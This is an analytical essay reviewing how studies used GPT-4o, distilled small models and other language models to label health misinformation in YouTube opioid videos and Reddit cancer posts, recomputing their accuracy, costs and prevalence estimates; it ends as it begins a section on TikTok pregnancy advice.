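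On the expert-labelled videos, the small models' macro F1 was between 0.60 and 0.78, well below GPT-4o's. This may be partly because each small model processes only the first 1,024 tokens (word fragments) of a video's text, roughly 750 English words. That covers about five minutes of normal speech, or less once the title and description are included, while the videos in the search results averaged just over seven minutes. The small models therefore miss claims made near the end of a long video, such as a speaker dismissing methadone in the last minute.

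Even the small models' scores are slightly too high, because the team used the same expert-labelled videos to choose the final version of each model and to calculate its published score. The team had trained three versions of each model, each handling rare categories differently. For the myth that only certain people are vulnerable, the three versions scored 0.62, 0.60 and 0.55, and the published score is 0.62. Only 16 videos in the sample supported that myth, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

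### How the small model inherits mistakes

A distilled model learns to predict the large model's output. If GPT-4o's mistakes were random, the small model would have trouble learning them and some would cancel out, but it can learn a consistent mistake as easily as a correct rule.

The study contains a possible example. To illustrate support for the myth that only people with certain characteristics are vulnerable to addiction, Jung and colleagues quote a passage that GPT-4o extracted from a video: "Why are Autistic people more prone to addiction?" The question implies that autistic people are at higher risk, not that nobody else is at risk, though the rest of the video may go further. If GPT-4o regularly treats talk of risk factors as support for this myth, the small model would learn to do the same and would apply that rule throughout the corpus. The prompt may encourage this kind of error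 because it counts "subtle undertones and implications" as support.

More training videos would not correct the errors that the small models learn from GPT-4o, since GPT-4o would label those videos too. The validation videos would not reveal these errors either. The small models matched GPT-4o's labels on 88% to 95% of them, but a small model that copied GPT-4o's errors perfectly would have scored 100%. Only the expert-labelled videos can reveal a mistake that both models make. On those, GPT-4o was wrong about 15% of the time on the myth that addiction is self-imposed, its lowest accuracy on any myth. Jung and colleagues publish accuracy and F1 for each myth but not sensitivity or precision for each label, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o more often labels a myth as present when it is absent or misses one that is there.

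### Two rules for sending cases back to GPT-4o

To recover some of the lost quality, the team let the small model pass cases to GPT-4o under two rules.

The confidence rule has GPT-4o assign the label when the small model's highest probability for any of the three labels falls below a threshold. The team tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that gave the best macro F1 on the cases left to the small model.

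The team computed the small model's F1 separately for "supports", "opposes" and "neither". Under the weak-label rule, GPT-4o assigns the label whenever the small model predicts a label on which it scored an F1 below 0.8, however confident the small model is.

The thresholds and the list of weak labels came from the 293 validation videos, which GPT-4o had labelled. The rules therefore identify cases where the small model is likely to differ from GPT-4o, and a mistake that both models make counts as correct. The validation set was also small. GPT-4o found only 25 videos supporting the "certain characteristics" myth among all 1,466, so about five would have been in the validation set.

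A case goes to GPT-4o if either rule applies. The results on the 305 expert-labelled videos were as follows.

| Myth | GPT-4o alone (macro F1) | Small model alone | Both together | Share sent to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces one drug with another | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 60% |
| Self-imposed, not a disease | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 57% |
| Abstinence is the goal | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 67% |
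| Only certain people | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 31% |
| Dependence is addiction | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 28% |
| Detoxification works | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 52% |
| Medication only briefly | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 44% |
| Kratom is safe | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 5% |

The combination scored nearly as high as GPT-4o on the first and third myths, but GPT-4o labelled most of those videos. On the myth about dependence and addiction, where the small model was weakest, the rules sent only 28% of the videos to GPT-4o, and the combined score was 0.14 below GPT-4o's. The team also tried two more elaborate measures of uncertainty on the replacement myth. Both reached 0.87, but they sent 90% of the videos to GPT-4o, which would have saved almost nothing.

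### One video, step by step

In one of the videos, a speaker taking Suboxone, a medicine that contains buprenorphine, applies the replacement myth to their own treatment, saying "it is an opioid so I don't count that as clean time".

The software joins the video's title, description, transcript and tags into one text, in that order, and cuts it off at 1,024 tokens. The small model for the replacement myth uses this text to produce three probabilities. Suppose they are 0.90 for "supports", 0.07 for "neither" and 0.03 for "opposes", and 0.90 is above the threshold. The confidence rule would accept the label, but the case still goes to GPT-4o if "supports" is a weak label for this myth. GPT-4o reads the video's text along with the five examples, identifies the remark about clean time, and returns its own label, which is final.

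Now suppose the speaker makes the remark near the end of a long video, after the cut-off. The small model processes only the earlier part, in which the speaker talks about their recovery, and returns "neither" with a probability of 0.95. The two rules don't apply, so this label is final and GPT-4o never processes the remark.

The other seven small models each label the same video for a different myth. If at least one of the eight final labels is "supports" and none is "opposes", the video counts as supporting opioid myths overall.

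### Why GPT-4o labelled so little of the corpus

The rules sent between 5% and 67% of the test videos to GPT-4o, depending on the myth. Over the whole corpus, they sent 70,777 of 1.3 million labels (5.4%).

The difference comes from the mix of videos. In the test sample, the share of videos sent to GPT-4o was close to the share that supported or opposed the myth. Experts found that 55% of the videos supported or opposed the abstinence myth, and the rules sent 67% to GPT-4o. For kratom, the figures were 9% and 5%, and the averages over the eight myths were 40% and 43%. The weak-label rule would produce this pattern if "supports" and "opposes" were usually weak labels and "neither" was a strong one. Jung and colleagues don't list the weak labels, but if "neither" had been among them, nearly the whole corpus would have gone to GPT-4o.

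Few videos in the corpus take a side. By the fifth level, YouTube's recommendations had moved away from opioids, and the final labels put 98.4% of the videos recommended at that level in the "neither" category. The small model identifies off-topic videos easily and with high confidence.

So GPT-4o mostly checks the small model's positive findings. It usually reviews videos that the small model wrongly labels as supporting a myth, but it reviews a wrong "neither" label only when the small model's confidence was low. This protects precision much better than sensitivity. GPT-4o's labels also have far more weight in the test scores than they had in the corpus, where nearly 95% of the labels came from the small model alone.

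### The check on 100 random videos

Jung and colleagues tested the combination on the corpus itself. Two of them, without the clinical researchers, labelled 100 random videos from it. They reached a kappa of 0.545, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. Against those labels, the combination's accuracy ranged from 0.97 to 1.00 across the myths, and its macro F1 from 0.77 to 1.00. They concluded that its performance was comparable to that in the earlier test.

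Jung and colleagues warn that these F1 scores are unstable because some categories are rare. For the kratom myth, 99 of the 100 videos were "neither", so the perfect macro F1 depends on the one video that supported the myth.

The accuracies imply roughly ten wrong labels out of 800, spread over three to ten videos. If the corpus has the same error rate, about 16,000 of its 1.3 million labels are wrong. Only a small share of the corpus supports or opposes any myth, so these errors could still greatly affect estimates of how common the myths are. The published scores do not separate missed myths from false alarms, and some of the ten apparent errors may be mistakes by the two researchers.

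### What the labelling cost

Jung and colleagues estimate that labelling the corpus would take an expert 8,209 hours and cost $59,517. GPT-4o would take 1,240 hours and cost $21,790. Combining GPT-4o with a cheaper model took about 300 hours and cost $1,282, which is 98% less than the expert and 94% less than GPT-4o alone.

The expert's figure assumes three minutes a video, the average that the six experts reported, at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. (Three minutes for each of 164,085 videos is actually 8,204 hours, but the difference is negligible.) Jung and colleagues present the wage as a lower bound, and it is far below what people with medical training earn. Joseph and colleagues paid their medical reviewers $22 to $35 an hour. At those rates, labelling would cost between $180,000 and $287,000 with one expert per video, and between $541,000 and $861,000 with three, which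 Jung and colleagues describe as standard.

Three minutes a video is probably too long. The experts took that long on a sample full of opioid videos, but they often stopped early on irrelevant ones, and most of the corpus is irrelevant. At one minute a video, a single expert would cost between $60,000 and $96,000. The published figure may be about right, because the low wage and the long viewing time partly cancel out.

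The $1,282 for the combination consists of $107 to rent a graphics processor and $1,175 for the 70,777 calls to GPT-4o. It leaves out several costs:

- GPT-4o's labels for the 1,466 training and validation videos took 11,728 calls, or about $195 at the study's own price per call.
- The six experts worked without pay. Counting each video once for every expert who labelled it, they labelled 780 videos, which at three minutes each is 39 hours. That would cost between $860 and $1,370 at the rates above, before any meetings.
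- The team spent further time writing the guidelines, settling disagreements and labelling the 100 random videos. Jung and colleagues give no hours for this work, although the experts' labelling alone was spread over nearly three months.

The first two items bring the total to between $2,300 and $2,900. Paying for the expert check would have cost about as much as producing the labels. Labelling with GPT-4o alone would have required the same check, so the saving compared with GPT-4o falls only from 94% to about 89%.

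The time figures are not directly comparable. Training 216 candidate models, 27 for each myth, on a single processor took 216 of the combination's 300 hours. GPT-4o's 1,240 hours are based on sending one request at a time, but a researcher can send many at once. An expert's 8,204 hours are about four years of full-time work.

The price of large models has also changed since the study. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version, to $0.20 and $1.20 at the end of July. The mid-range version, Terra, fell to $2 and $12. OpenAI lists a model called chat-latest at $5 and $30. The table applies these prices to the study's token counts, which were about 6,067 input tokens and 144 output tokens per call.

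| Method | Cost of labelling the corpus |
|---|---|
| One expert per video, $22 to $35 an hour, three minutes each | $180,000 to $287,000 |
| One expert per video, minimum wage, as published | $59,500 |
| chat-latest alone | $45,500 |
| GPT-4o alone, as published | $21,800 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra alone | $18,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna alone | $1,800 |
| Small model with GPT-4o, as published | $1,282 |
| Small model with GPT-5.6 Luna | $205 |

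These costs are estimates. The actual costs could be higher if newer models write longer answers, or lower because every prompt for a given myth opens with the same definitions and examples, and OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for repeated input on chat-latest. Someone would also have to test Luna on the expert-labelled videos before trusting it.

Still, the case for the small model is weaker than it was in 2025, when it saved about $20,500. Compared with Luna, it would save about $1,600, and the researchers would have to train 216 models and accept lower scores on most of the myths. If Luna is at least as accurate as GPT-4o on these videos, labelling everything with it would be the better choice for a corpus of this size. A small model would still make sense for a corpus of many millions of videos. Jung and colleagues also mention that its owner controls it, whereas a company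 can change a model like GPT-4o between one study and the next.

Researchers could also have one expert label every video in the first level of recommendations, which has the highest share of myths and contains only 3,107 different videos. This would take about 155 hours and cost $3,400 to $5,400, and GPT-4o's errors would not affect the result.

### Myths in search results and recommendations

About 20% of the search results supported at least one myth, 30% opposed myths and 51% did neither. No more than 9% of the results supported any single myth. The proportions varied a lot with the subject of the search, and the preprint by Jung and colleagues gives the full breakdown. Among results for kratom, 36% supported a myth and 22% opposed one. The figures were 36% and 40% for methadone, and 25% and 56% for Suboxone. Only 2% of videos about Narcan, the overdose antidote, supported a myth.

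YouTube's default order, by relevance, gave the most favourable results. Sorting by upload date, view count or rating moved the balance towards the myths. The search phrase "methadone detox" had the highest balance of myth-supporting videos, which is unsurprising, as people who type it probably want to stop taking methadone.

Among the first-level recommendations, 4.9% supported a myth and 16.4% opposed one. By the fifth level, the figures were 0.3% and 1.3%. Overall, YouTube's recommendations led away from opioid myths, mainly because they led away from the topic of opioids. But of the recommendations alongside videos that supported a myth, 12.7% led to another supporting video at the first level and 22.2% at the fifth. Alongside videos that opposed myths, the corresponding shares were 5.4% and 3.3%.

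This trend, which Jung and colleagues find concerning, may only show that YouTube recommends videos on the same subject. More than a third of the search results for kratom and methadone supported a myth, so a viewer who stayed on either subject would often see such videos, even if YouTube's recommendations didn't take the myths into account.

Labelling errors could have affected all of these figures. Jung and colleagues warned in the preprint that errors in the pipeline might influence the analysis, and in the published version they added that errors might also influence the training of the small models. They describe the system as a research tool that needs expert oversight and is "not intended to replace expert judgment".

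The caution applies unequally to the two sets of findings. The small model was not used for the search results. Experts labelled 310 of those videos and GPT-4o labelled the rest. The main risk there comes from combining eight labels, one for each myth, into one. If GPT-4o wrongly answered "supports" for 1% of neutral videos on each myth, and its errors on different myths were independent, nearly 8% of neutral videos would end up in the supporting group. Errors at that rate could account for a noticeable part of the 20%.

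The recommendation figures depend mostly on the small model. False alarms must be rare at the fifth level, because only 0.3% of the recommendations there carry a "supports" label. Missed myths are the greater concern, because the true share of supporting videos could be well above 0.3%. The 12.7% and 22.2% could also be too high, if the models made the same mistake about several similar videos that YouTube recommends alongside one another. An expert could settle this by checking a few hundred of these pairs, which would take a few days at three minutes a video.

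## Cancer posts on Reddit: 21 models and a rare category

Few videos in the opioid corpus took a side on any myth, and misinformation is just as rare in Reddit's cancer communities. Pessianzadeh and colleagues collected 243,538 posts from 24 communities about breast, lung, colon and prostate cancer. They removed posts that were empty, deleted, very short or written by automated accounts, which left about 134,200. In the version of the study dated 14 July 2026, they estimated that about 6% of the posts contained misinformation. For a later revision, they had experts label more posts, switched to different labelling models and kept only the posts that two models both flagged. That left 1,730 posts, or 1.3% of the corpus.

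The July figure is more than four times the revised one, although both cover the same posts and come from models that had scored well against the experts' labels. Most of the difference comes from the rarity of misinformation and the way the researchers chose the test posts.

### Seven questions about each post

The experts first decided whether a post contained misinformation and, if it did, answered six more questions. They recorded whether the post was about screening or treatment, whether the writer was seeking or sharing information, and which of eight topics the claim belonged to. They classified how the claim misled, using categories such as "fabricated content" for pure invention and "false context" for true information in the wrong setting. They rated the risk as low, moderate or high. Finally, they recorded the writer's stance, because a person can repeat a false claim to reject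 it.

The last question affects what a count of misinformation means. In one post, a patient reports a dentist's theory that the particle accelerator at CERN had caused the cancer, and calls the theory crazy. The post counts as containing misinformation, with the stance "rejects". In *Identifying Misinformation About Unproven Cancer Treatments on Social Media*, Fridman, Boyles and colleagues (2025) instead classified posts on X (formerly Twitter) that mocked or debunked a false cure as free of misinformation. They did the same with ambiguous posts, such as one by a pancreatic cancer patient who wrote that holistic care had "made all the difference" without explaining to what. Any post that mixed true and false statements counted as misinformation.

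The experts found misinformation in 161 of 400 Reddit posts, and in 12 of the 161 the writer rejected the false claim. Those 12 would probably have counted as harmless under the rules for X.

### Only posts on which four models agreed

A random sample would have contained very few cases of misinformation, so Pessianzadeh and colleagues used language models to find suspect posts. Qwen, a model that anyone can download and run, labelled part of the corpus. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 then labelled every post that Qwen had flagged and a random selection of those it had not. The researchers kept a post only if all four models gave it the same label. All four flagged 369 posts. The experts received 200 of these and 200 posts that no model had flagged.

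The filter excluded a post if even one model labelled it differently from the rest, so it probably removed many of the sarcastic remarks, personal anecdotes, implied claims and mixtures of fact and error that Pessianzadeh and colleagues list among the hardest cases for a model.

The filter also made the experts' task easier. Their kappa for the presence of misinformation was 0.85. Fridman and colleagues had two people label 1,064 posts picked at random from their collection, including borderline ones, and the Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68. The filter must explain some of this gap, but it may not explain all of it, because different people applied different rules to the two sets.

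### Where the specialists disagreed

A kappa of 0.85 means that the two cancer specialists disagreed on roughly 30 of the 400 posts. An experienced oncologist settled those disagreements. Kappa was only 0.30 for how risky the misinformation was, and the specialists probably agreed on just 50% to 60% of the posts. Pessianzadeh and colleagues attribute the low agreement on some questions to subjective judgements about potential harm, how a claim is framed and what the writer intends.

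Two posts about the same myth show why harm is hard to rate. In one, which the study gives as an example of moderate risk, a woman awaiting a biopsy has heard from a friend that the procedure could spread the cancer, and doesn't know what to do. In the other, an example of high risk, a woman with a lump in her breast has heard the same theory, doesn't want a biopsy, distrusts doctors and has read that castor oil works. The second woman seems closer to refusing care, but the myth could lead either of them to delay a diagnosis. Experts would give both posts the same level if they rated the claim, but not if they rated the writer's likely behaviour.

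Framing is hard to judge because the categories overlap. The study's example of "imposter content" (fake or falsely attributed sources) is a list of foods said to help with breast cancer. As paraphrased, the post cites no source, so "misleading content" would fit at least as well.

The third difficulty is judging a writer's intent. One Reddit user found the website of a man who says he beat colon cancer naturally. The user thinks chemotherapy might do more harm than good and asks whether the site is legitimate. The study labels the post as both accepting and questioning the claim, but another expert might reasonably see only a question.

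In the July version, the researchers tested models only on posts whose label the two specialists agreed on. In the revised version, they included the disputed posts and used the final ruling as the reference label. They tested Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash both times. These are its F1 scores with four examples of each category in the prompt, next to the specialists' agreement on the first 221 posts they labelled.

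| Question | Experts' kappa | F1, disputed posts left out | F1, disputed posts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening or treatment | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Seeking or sharing information | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| How the claim misleads | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Risk | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Stance | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Topic | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

All six scores fell. The later test also used more posts and different examples, so the disputed posts may not explain the whole fall. Still, a score that leaves out disputed posts measures a model only on posts the experts found easy to label. A researcher who applies the model to a corpus can't leave out the disputed posts, because nobody knows which they are.

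### Risk labels that do worse than a constant guess

In the revised version, Gemini with three examples per category labelled risk best, with a weighted F1 of 0.40. It gave the same risk level as the experts on 39% of 149 posts. Experts rated about 89 of those posts low risk, so labelling every post "low" would have matched the experts on 60% of them, with a weighted F1 of about 0.45.

When Gemini was wrong, it tended to rate the risk too high. It was right on about 58 posts, so even if all of those were low-risk, it must have overrated at least 31 other low-risk posts. The prompt's wording may be responsible. It defines moderate risk as content that "may influence beliefs, perceptions, or minor health-related decisions", and nearly any false claim about cancer may influence somebody's beliefs. The experts evidently read this definition less literally, since they rated 58% of the posts as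 low risk.

Better prompts or newer models could improve these scores a little, but agreement between two oncologists was low (a kappa of 0.30), so a model has few consistent labels to learn from. A researcher who needs severity labels would do better to replace the three levels with narrower questions that experts can answer from the text, such as whether the writer says they are refusing a test or stopping a treatment.

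### Twenty-one models with similar scores

Deciding whether a post contained misinformation was much easier. Pessianzadeh and colleagues tested 21 models, 14 from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Each model received the definition of misinformation and zero to five examples of each category. GPT-4o, which also labelled the opioid videos, was among the best, with a weighted F1 of about 0.89. The published scores and the number of posts in each category imply these counts for the 390 test posts.

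| | GPT-4o: misinformation | GPT-4o: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: misinformation | 153 | 3 | 156 |
| Experts: other | 40 | 194 | 234 |
| Total | 193 | 197 | 390 |

Sensitivity is 0.98, specificity 0.83 and precision 0.79. GPT-4o missed almost nothing, but a fifth of its flags were wrong.

Surprisingly, a model from May 2024 matched or beat models released two years later. The most likely reason is that the filter had removed the posts on which a better model could have done better. The July results also suggest this. With no examples in the prompt, 15 of the 21 models had an F1 between 0.88 and 0.93 on 130 posts, a range of about six posts. Examples mainly helped weak models. With one example of each category, Meta's small Llama 3.1 rose from 0.73 to 0.87 and GPT-5.4-nano from 0.72 to 0.90, while the leading models gained 0.02 or less.

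Small differences in scores are a poor basis for choosing a labelling model. In July, the researchers tested the eight best combinations of model and prompt on another 62 posts. GPT-5 did best, with scores that imply three errors, against seven for each of the two lowest-ranked combinations. Another table in the same version of the paper lists ten errors for GPT-5 on those posts, which would have placed it last.

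A model's labels can also change from one run to another. GPT-5.4 was one of the four models that all had to flag a post before it entered the sample as suspected misinformation. In the July test without examples, it flagged only 77% of the posts that the experts had confirmed as misinformation, though it must have flagged nearly all of them before. The researchers probably used a different prompt for the test. About 13 of 57 clear cases changed category for one model, so which posts count as unanimous depends partly on how the researchers prompted the models.

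### How often the experts overruled four models

The experts' labels can also be used to check the filter. Pessianzadeh and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 between the labels the four models had agreed on and the experts' final labels. They don't give the underlying counts, but simple arithmetic is enough to work them out.

The model labelled half of the 400 posts "misinformation" and half "other", so chance agreement is 0.5 however the other labeller split them. With a kappa of 0.78, the observed agreement must be 0.5 + 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.89, which means the labels matched on 356 posts and differed on 44.

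The 44 mismatches are posts that the models flagged but the experts cleared, and m posts that the models left unflagged but the experts judged to be misinformation. The experts found misinformation in 161 posts, so 161 − m of these were among the 200 flagged posts, and the experts cleared the other 200 − (161 − m) = 39 + m. The mismatches therefore total 39 + 2m = 44, which gives m = 2.5. Since kappa is rounded, m could be two or three.

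Two oncologists and their referee confirmed misinformation in 158 or 159 (about 79%) of the 200 posts that all four models, from three companies, had flagged. They cleared the other 41 or 42. Among the 200 posts that no model had flagged, they found two or three with misinformation.

GPT-4o, which was not one of the unanimous four, made nearly the same number of errors. It wrongly flagged 40 posts and missed three, while the four wrongly flagged 41 or 42 and missed two or three. Its errors are very unlikely to have fallen on different posts, because only about 200 posts in the sample were flagged by any model.

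### Why the test specificity fails in the corpus

A specificity of 0.83 means that GPT-4o wrongly flags 17% of posts without misinformation. The corpus contains about 133,800 posts that the experts didn't label, and nearly all of them are presumably free of misinformation. At that rate, GPT-4o would have wrongly flagged about 22,900 posts, but it flagged only 2,933 in total.

GPT-4o's specificity in the corpus must therefore be much higher than in the test. Even if all 2,933 flags were wrong, it would be about 0.98. The test figure is low because of how the researchers chose the sample. Of the 239 posts that the experts didn't label as misinformation, 41 or 42 were included only because four models had wrongly flagged them. These posts make up 17% of the group, the same share that GPT-4o wrongly flagged. Had the researchers drawn 2,000 unflagged posts instead of 200, the same model would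 have had a specificity of about 0.98.

A model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in a sample and in the full corpus if the posts within each category are equally hard to label in both. Only precision then changes with prevalence, the true share of misinformation in the corpus. Researchers often assume this, by analogy with a medical test, but an enriched sample usually doesn't meet the condition, because the search that finds more misinformation also finds more posts that resemble it.

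Precision depends on both specificity and prevalence. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 posts at GPT-4o's test sensitivity of 0.98 and specificity of 0.83. The last column gives the precision if specificity were 0.98 instead.

| Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Precision (specificity 0.83) | Precision (specificity 0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, as in the test | 3,923 | 1,026 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
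| 20% | 1,962 | 1,368 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 981 | 1,538 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 490 | 1,624 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| 2% | 196 | 1,675 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 98 | 1,692 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

The number of false flags hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all posts are free of misinformation whether the prevalence is 10% or 1%. The number of correct flags falls with the prevalence. At 2%, even if a model wrongly flags only one in 50 of the posts without misinformation, about half of its flags are wrong.

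Small differences in specificity determine whether the labels for such a rare category are usable. At a specificity of 0.99, about 1,300 of GPT-4o's 2,933 flags in the corpus would be false, or 45%. At 0.995, about 660 would be false, or 23%. The test included fewer than 200 ordinary posts that no model had flagged, far too few to tell 0.99 from 0.995.

Most of the posts counted as misinformation in the July estimate of 6% could have been false alarms. GPT-5 flagged 7,949 posts in the corpus. Its specificity was 0.95 on the 62 posts used to choose it, and if it had also wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless posts in the corpus, that alone would have produced about 6,700 flags. The true rate of false flags could have been well below 5%, because the specificity rests on two errors among about 38 posts.

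### What agreement between two models gains

The researchers sensibly addressed this problem by requiring two models to agree. Of the 2,933 posts that GPT-4o flagged, they kept the 1,730 that a second model also flagged.

If two models make independent mistakes, counting only the posts that both flag greatly reduces false positives. Two models that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless posts would both flag the same one only 0.01% of the time, or about 13 times in the whole corpus. Sensitivity also falls, because a post with real misinformation drops out if either model misses it. If each model finds 90% of the misinformation, both would flag only 81% of it.

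The two models' errors were far from independent. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 40 of the 234 harmless posts, and the second model wrongly flagged 37 of the same 40. If the second model had wrongly flagged 40 harmless posts at random, the two would have shared about seven errors. Flagging a post only when both models agreed would have raised specificity only from 0.83 to 0.84.

The results were better on the corpus than in the test. The second model rejected 41% of GPT-4o's flags there, and many of the rejected flags were probably false. The two models' mistakes overlap in the test partly because of how the sample was chosen. The harmless posts that looked suspicious were included because they had misled four models at once, so they would probably mislead a fifth and a sixth too. The test therefore exaggerates the overlap, but we can't tell by how much.

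It is clear, though, that some mistakes survived. Pessianzadeh and colleagues used software to group the passages that the models had cited as evidence of misinformation, and published examples from each group. Several of the passages are true or are not about cancer:

- One writer had read that radiation "can expose one to cancer later in life". Radiotherapy does slightly raise the risk of a second cancer, and doctors warn patients about it.
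- Another wrote that colon cancer is increasing but is "still very rare before 40 years old", which is correct.
- A third complained about a husband's "stupid claims" that vaccines cause cancer. The claim is false, but the writer is objecting to it.
- Two more recommended a spray of green tea and Greek yogurt for urinary infections, home remedies that the writers don't connect with cancer.

The posts may have contained other statements that were false. But if the models based their labels on these passages, the labels are either wrong or right for the wrong reason.

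The last pair of passages may come from r/Prostatitis, a community for people with an inflamed prostate, which is not a cancer. The revised version reports 403 posts with misinformation there, 21% of the 1,892 it lists across all communities. That total apparently includes the posts labelled by the experts. In July, GPT-5 had flagged 415 posts in r/Prostatitis. The count fell much more in r/breastcancer, from 3,327 to 667, and in r/colonoscopy, from 606 to 78. As a result, r/Prostatitis went from the lowest rate of misinformation among the eight largest communities to the third highest. The study's prompt covers only claims about cancer, but a claim about an untested remedy in a prostate forum looks very similar. If both models missed the difference, requiring them to agree wouldn't have removed any of these posts.

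The experts' confirmation rate of 79% doesn't directly apply to the 1,730 posts either, because it describes posts that four models had flagged. There were only 369 of those, and the experts labelled 200 of them, so at most 169 of the retained posts had been flagged by four models. The other 1,561 or more had been flagged by two models and had no expert check. Reading a random 200 of them would be enough to estimate the precision to within about six or seven percentage points.

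### The misinformation that no model flagged

Missed posts are harder to count. The experts found misinformation in two or three of the 200 sampled posts that no model had flagged, or 1% to 1.5%. The study did not retain about 132,000 posts in the corpus, most of which resemble these unflagged posts. If the same share of them contained misinformation, the study would have missed between 1,300 and 2,000 posts, about as many as the 1,730 it retained.

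With two misses in 200, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.1% to 3.6%, and with three it runs from 0.3% to 4.3%. The number of missed posts could therefore be anywhere from 160 to 5,700.

If 79% of the 1,730 retained posts (about 1,370) are actually misinformation, the study found between a fifth and nine tenths of the misinformation in the corpus, with a central estimate of less than half. GPT-4o's sensitivity in the test was higher, at 0.98, because four other models had already found almost all of the misinformation in the test. The test therefore measured how often GPT-4o flagged what similar models flagged, and included little of the misinformation that language models overlook.

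Under the same assumptions, the prevalence of misinformation is between about 1% and 5%. To estimate the miss rate to within a quarter of a percentage point, experts would need to label about 7,600 random unflagged posts, nearly twenty times the number in the study. A smaller random sample would still help, and statisticians have methods for combining it with the models' labels to correct an estimate. The corrected estimate would come with a range showing its uncertainty, which the 1.3% figure lacks.

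### Searching for the category instead of the whole corpus

Some researchers avoid the problem of a rare category by narrowing the corpus. Fridman and colleagues wrote 176 search queries for unproven treatments, such as alkaline diets and vitamin B17, and collected 45,791 matching posts from X. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, was trained on a labelled subset and flagged 13,046 of the 45,791 posts, or 28%. With so many posts flagged, a moderate rate of false alarms does much less damage than it would on Reddit. But the 28% applies only to posts that match the queries, so it leaves out misinformation about anything the researchers didn't search for.

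One of the researchers then labelled 960 posts without seeing the model's labels. The model's sensitivity was 82%, its specificity 86% and its accuracy 83%. Fridman and colleagues describe the 960 posts as a random subset, but these figures don't fit that description. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how many posts do and don't contain misinformation. For it to be 83%, at least half of the 960 posts must have contained misinformation, even allowing for rounding, but the model flagged only 28% of the full collection. Either the sample deliberately included a large share of flagged posts or one of the figures is wrong.

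BERT's specificity also varied with the treatment. It wrongly flagged 14% of harmless posts overall, so if these errors were spread evenly, it should have flagged at least about 14% of any large group of posts. It flagged only 4% of the 1,144 posts on physical procedures such as acupuncture, but 59% of posts on diets. The false flags must have been concentrated in some treatments, most likely those where true and false claims use similar words, which an overall specificity does not show.

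Differences in what researchers collect also explain why earlier estimates were so much higher than 1.3%. Fridman and colleagues cite research that found misinformation in about 30% of cancer posts on Facebook, Reddit, Pinterest and X, and in two thirds of the most shared posts about prostate cancer. Some of this work looked only at popular content. CancerNetwork's *Social Media Proves to Be a Landscape of Misinformation on Cancer* describes a study of articles and blogs shared on four platforms in 2018 and 2019. Two experts on each type of cancer rated every article, and those rated as anything from a mixture of true and false to wholly false counted as misinformation. A popular article about a cancer cure is much more likely to contain a false claim than a patient's post about hair loss or an appointment. The difference between 30% and 1.3% is therefore not evidence that misinformation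 has declined or that Reddit is unusually reliable.

### How the filter changed the findings

The models then answered the other six questions about each flagged post. The results changed as much between the two versions of the study as the number of posts did.

| Share of posts with misinformation | Expert-labelled sample (161 posts) | July version (7,949 posts) | Revised version (1,730 posts) |
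|---|---|---|---|
| About unproven or alternative treatments | 62% | 10% | 45% |
| About diagnosis and screening | 6% | 42% | 17% |
| About the safety or effectiveness of conventional treatments | 13% | 37% | 16% |
| Writer accepts the claim, with or without questions | 81% | 23% | 50% |
| Low risk | 58% | 73% | 30% |
| Moderate risk | 31% | 16% | 54% |
| High risk | 11% | 11% | 16% |

In July, Pessianzadeh and colleagues concluded that cancer misinformation on Reddit was mainly about screening and conventional treatment, and much less about "miracle" cures. They recommended that health communicators address patients' fears and distrust. In their revised version, unproven treatments are by far the largest topic.

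The later figures aren't necessarily more accurate. Most models will flag a post that recommends a deworming drug for prostate cancer, because the claim is obvious. They are much more likely to disagree about a patient who mentions in passing that they half believe mammograms do more harm than good. Requiring two models to agree removes many false alarms about worried patients, but it also removes subtler misinformation. Removing either kind of post raises the share about unproven treatments. The experts' sample can't show whether the later figures are more accurate, because it had gone through a stricter version of the same filter, with four models instead of two.

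The change in risk levels has a different cause. The share of low-risk posts fell from 73% in July to 30% in the revised version, even though Gemini 3.0 Flash had the best score for risk both times, with two examples per category in July and three in the revision. The retained posts may well be more serious on average, as blatant claims about cures tend to be. But Gemini rated many posts as riskier than the experts did, and the experts rated 58% of a sample full of blatant claims as low risk. The estimate that 16% of posts (274) are high risk depends on a model that matched the experts less often than always guessing the same level would have, and the experts themselves seldom agreed about risk.

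## Pregnancy advice on TikTok: single claims and whole videos

The cancer specialists rated risk on three levels and seldom agreed. In *RELIANCE*, Balloli, Chi and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians two simpler questions about pregnancy advice on TikTok: whether a statement was accurate and whether it was harmful. The study then tested how much a model's score depends on whether it labels a single statement or a whole video.

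### From a search question to a labelled passage

The researchers began with 56 questions that people ask before, during and after pregnancy. Some came from Reddit, a health-information app, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists or the clinicians' practice, and GPT-4o wrote the rest, which the clinicians checked. In January 2025 the researchers searched TikTok for each question from a new account, so that earlier viewing would not influence the results. They collected the first six videos for each question, 336 in total, with a median of 72,000 views.

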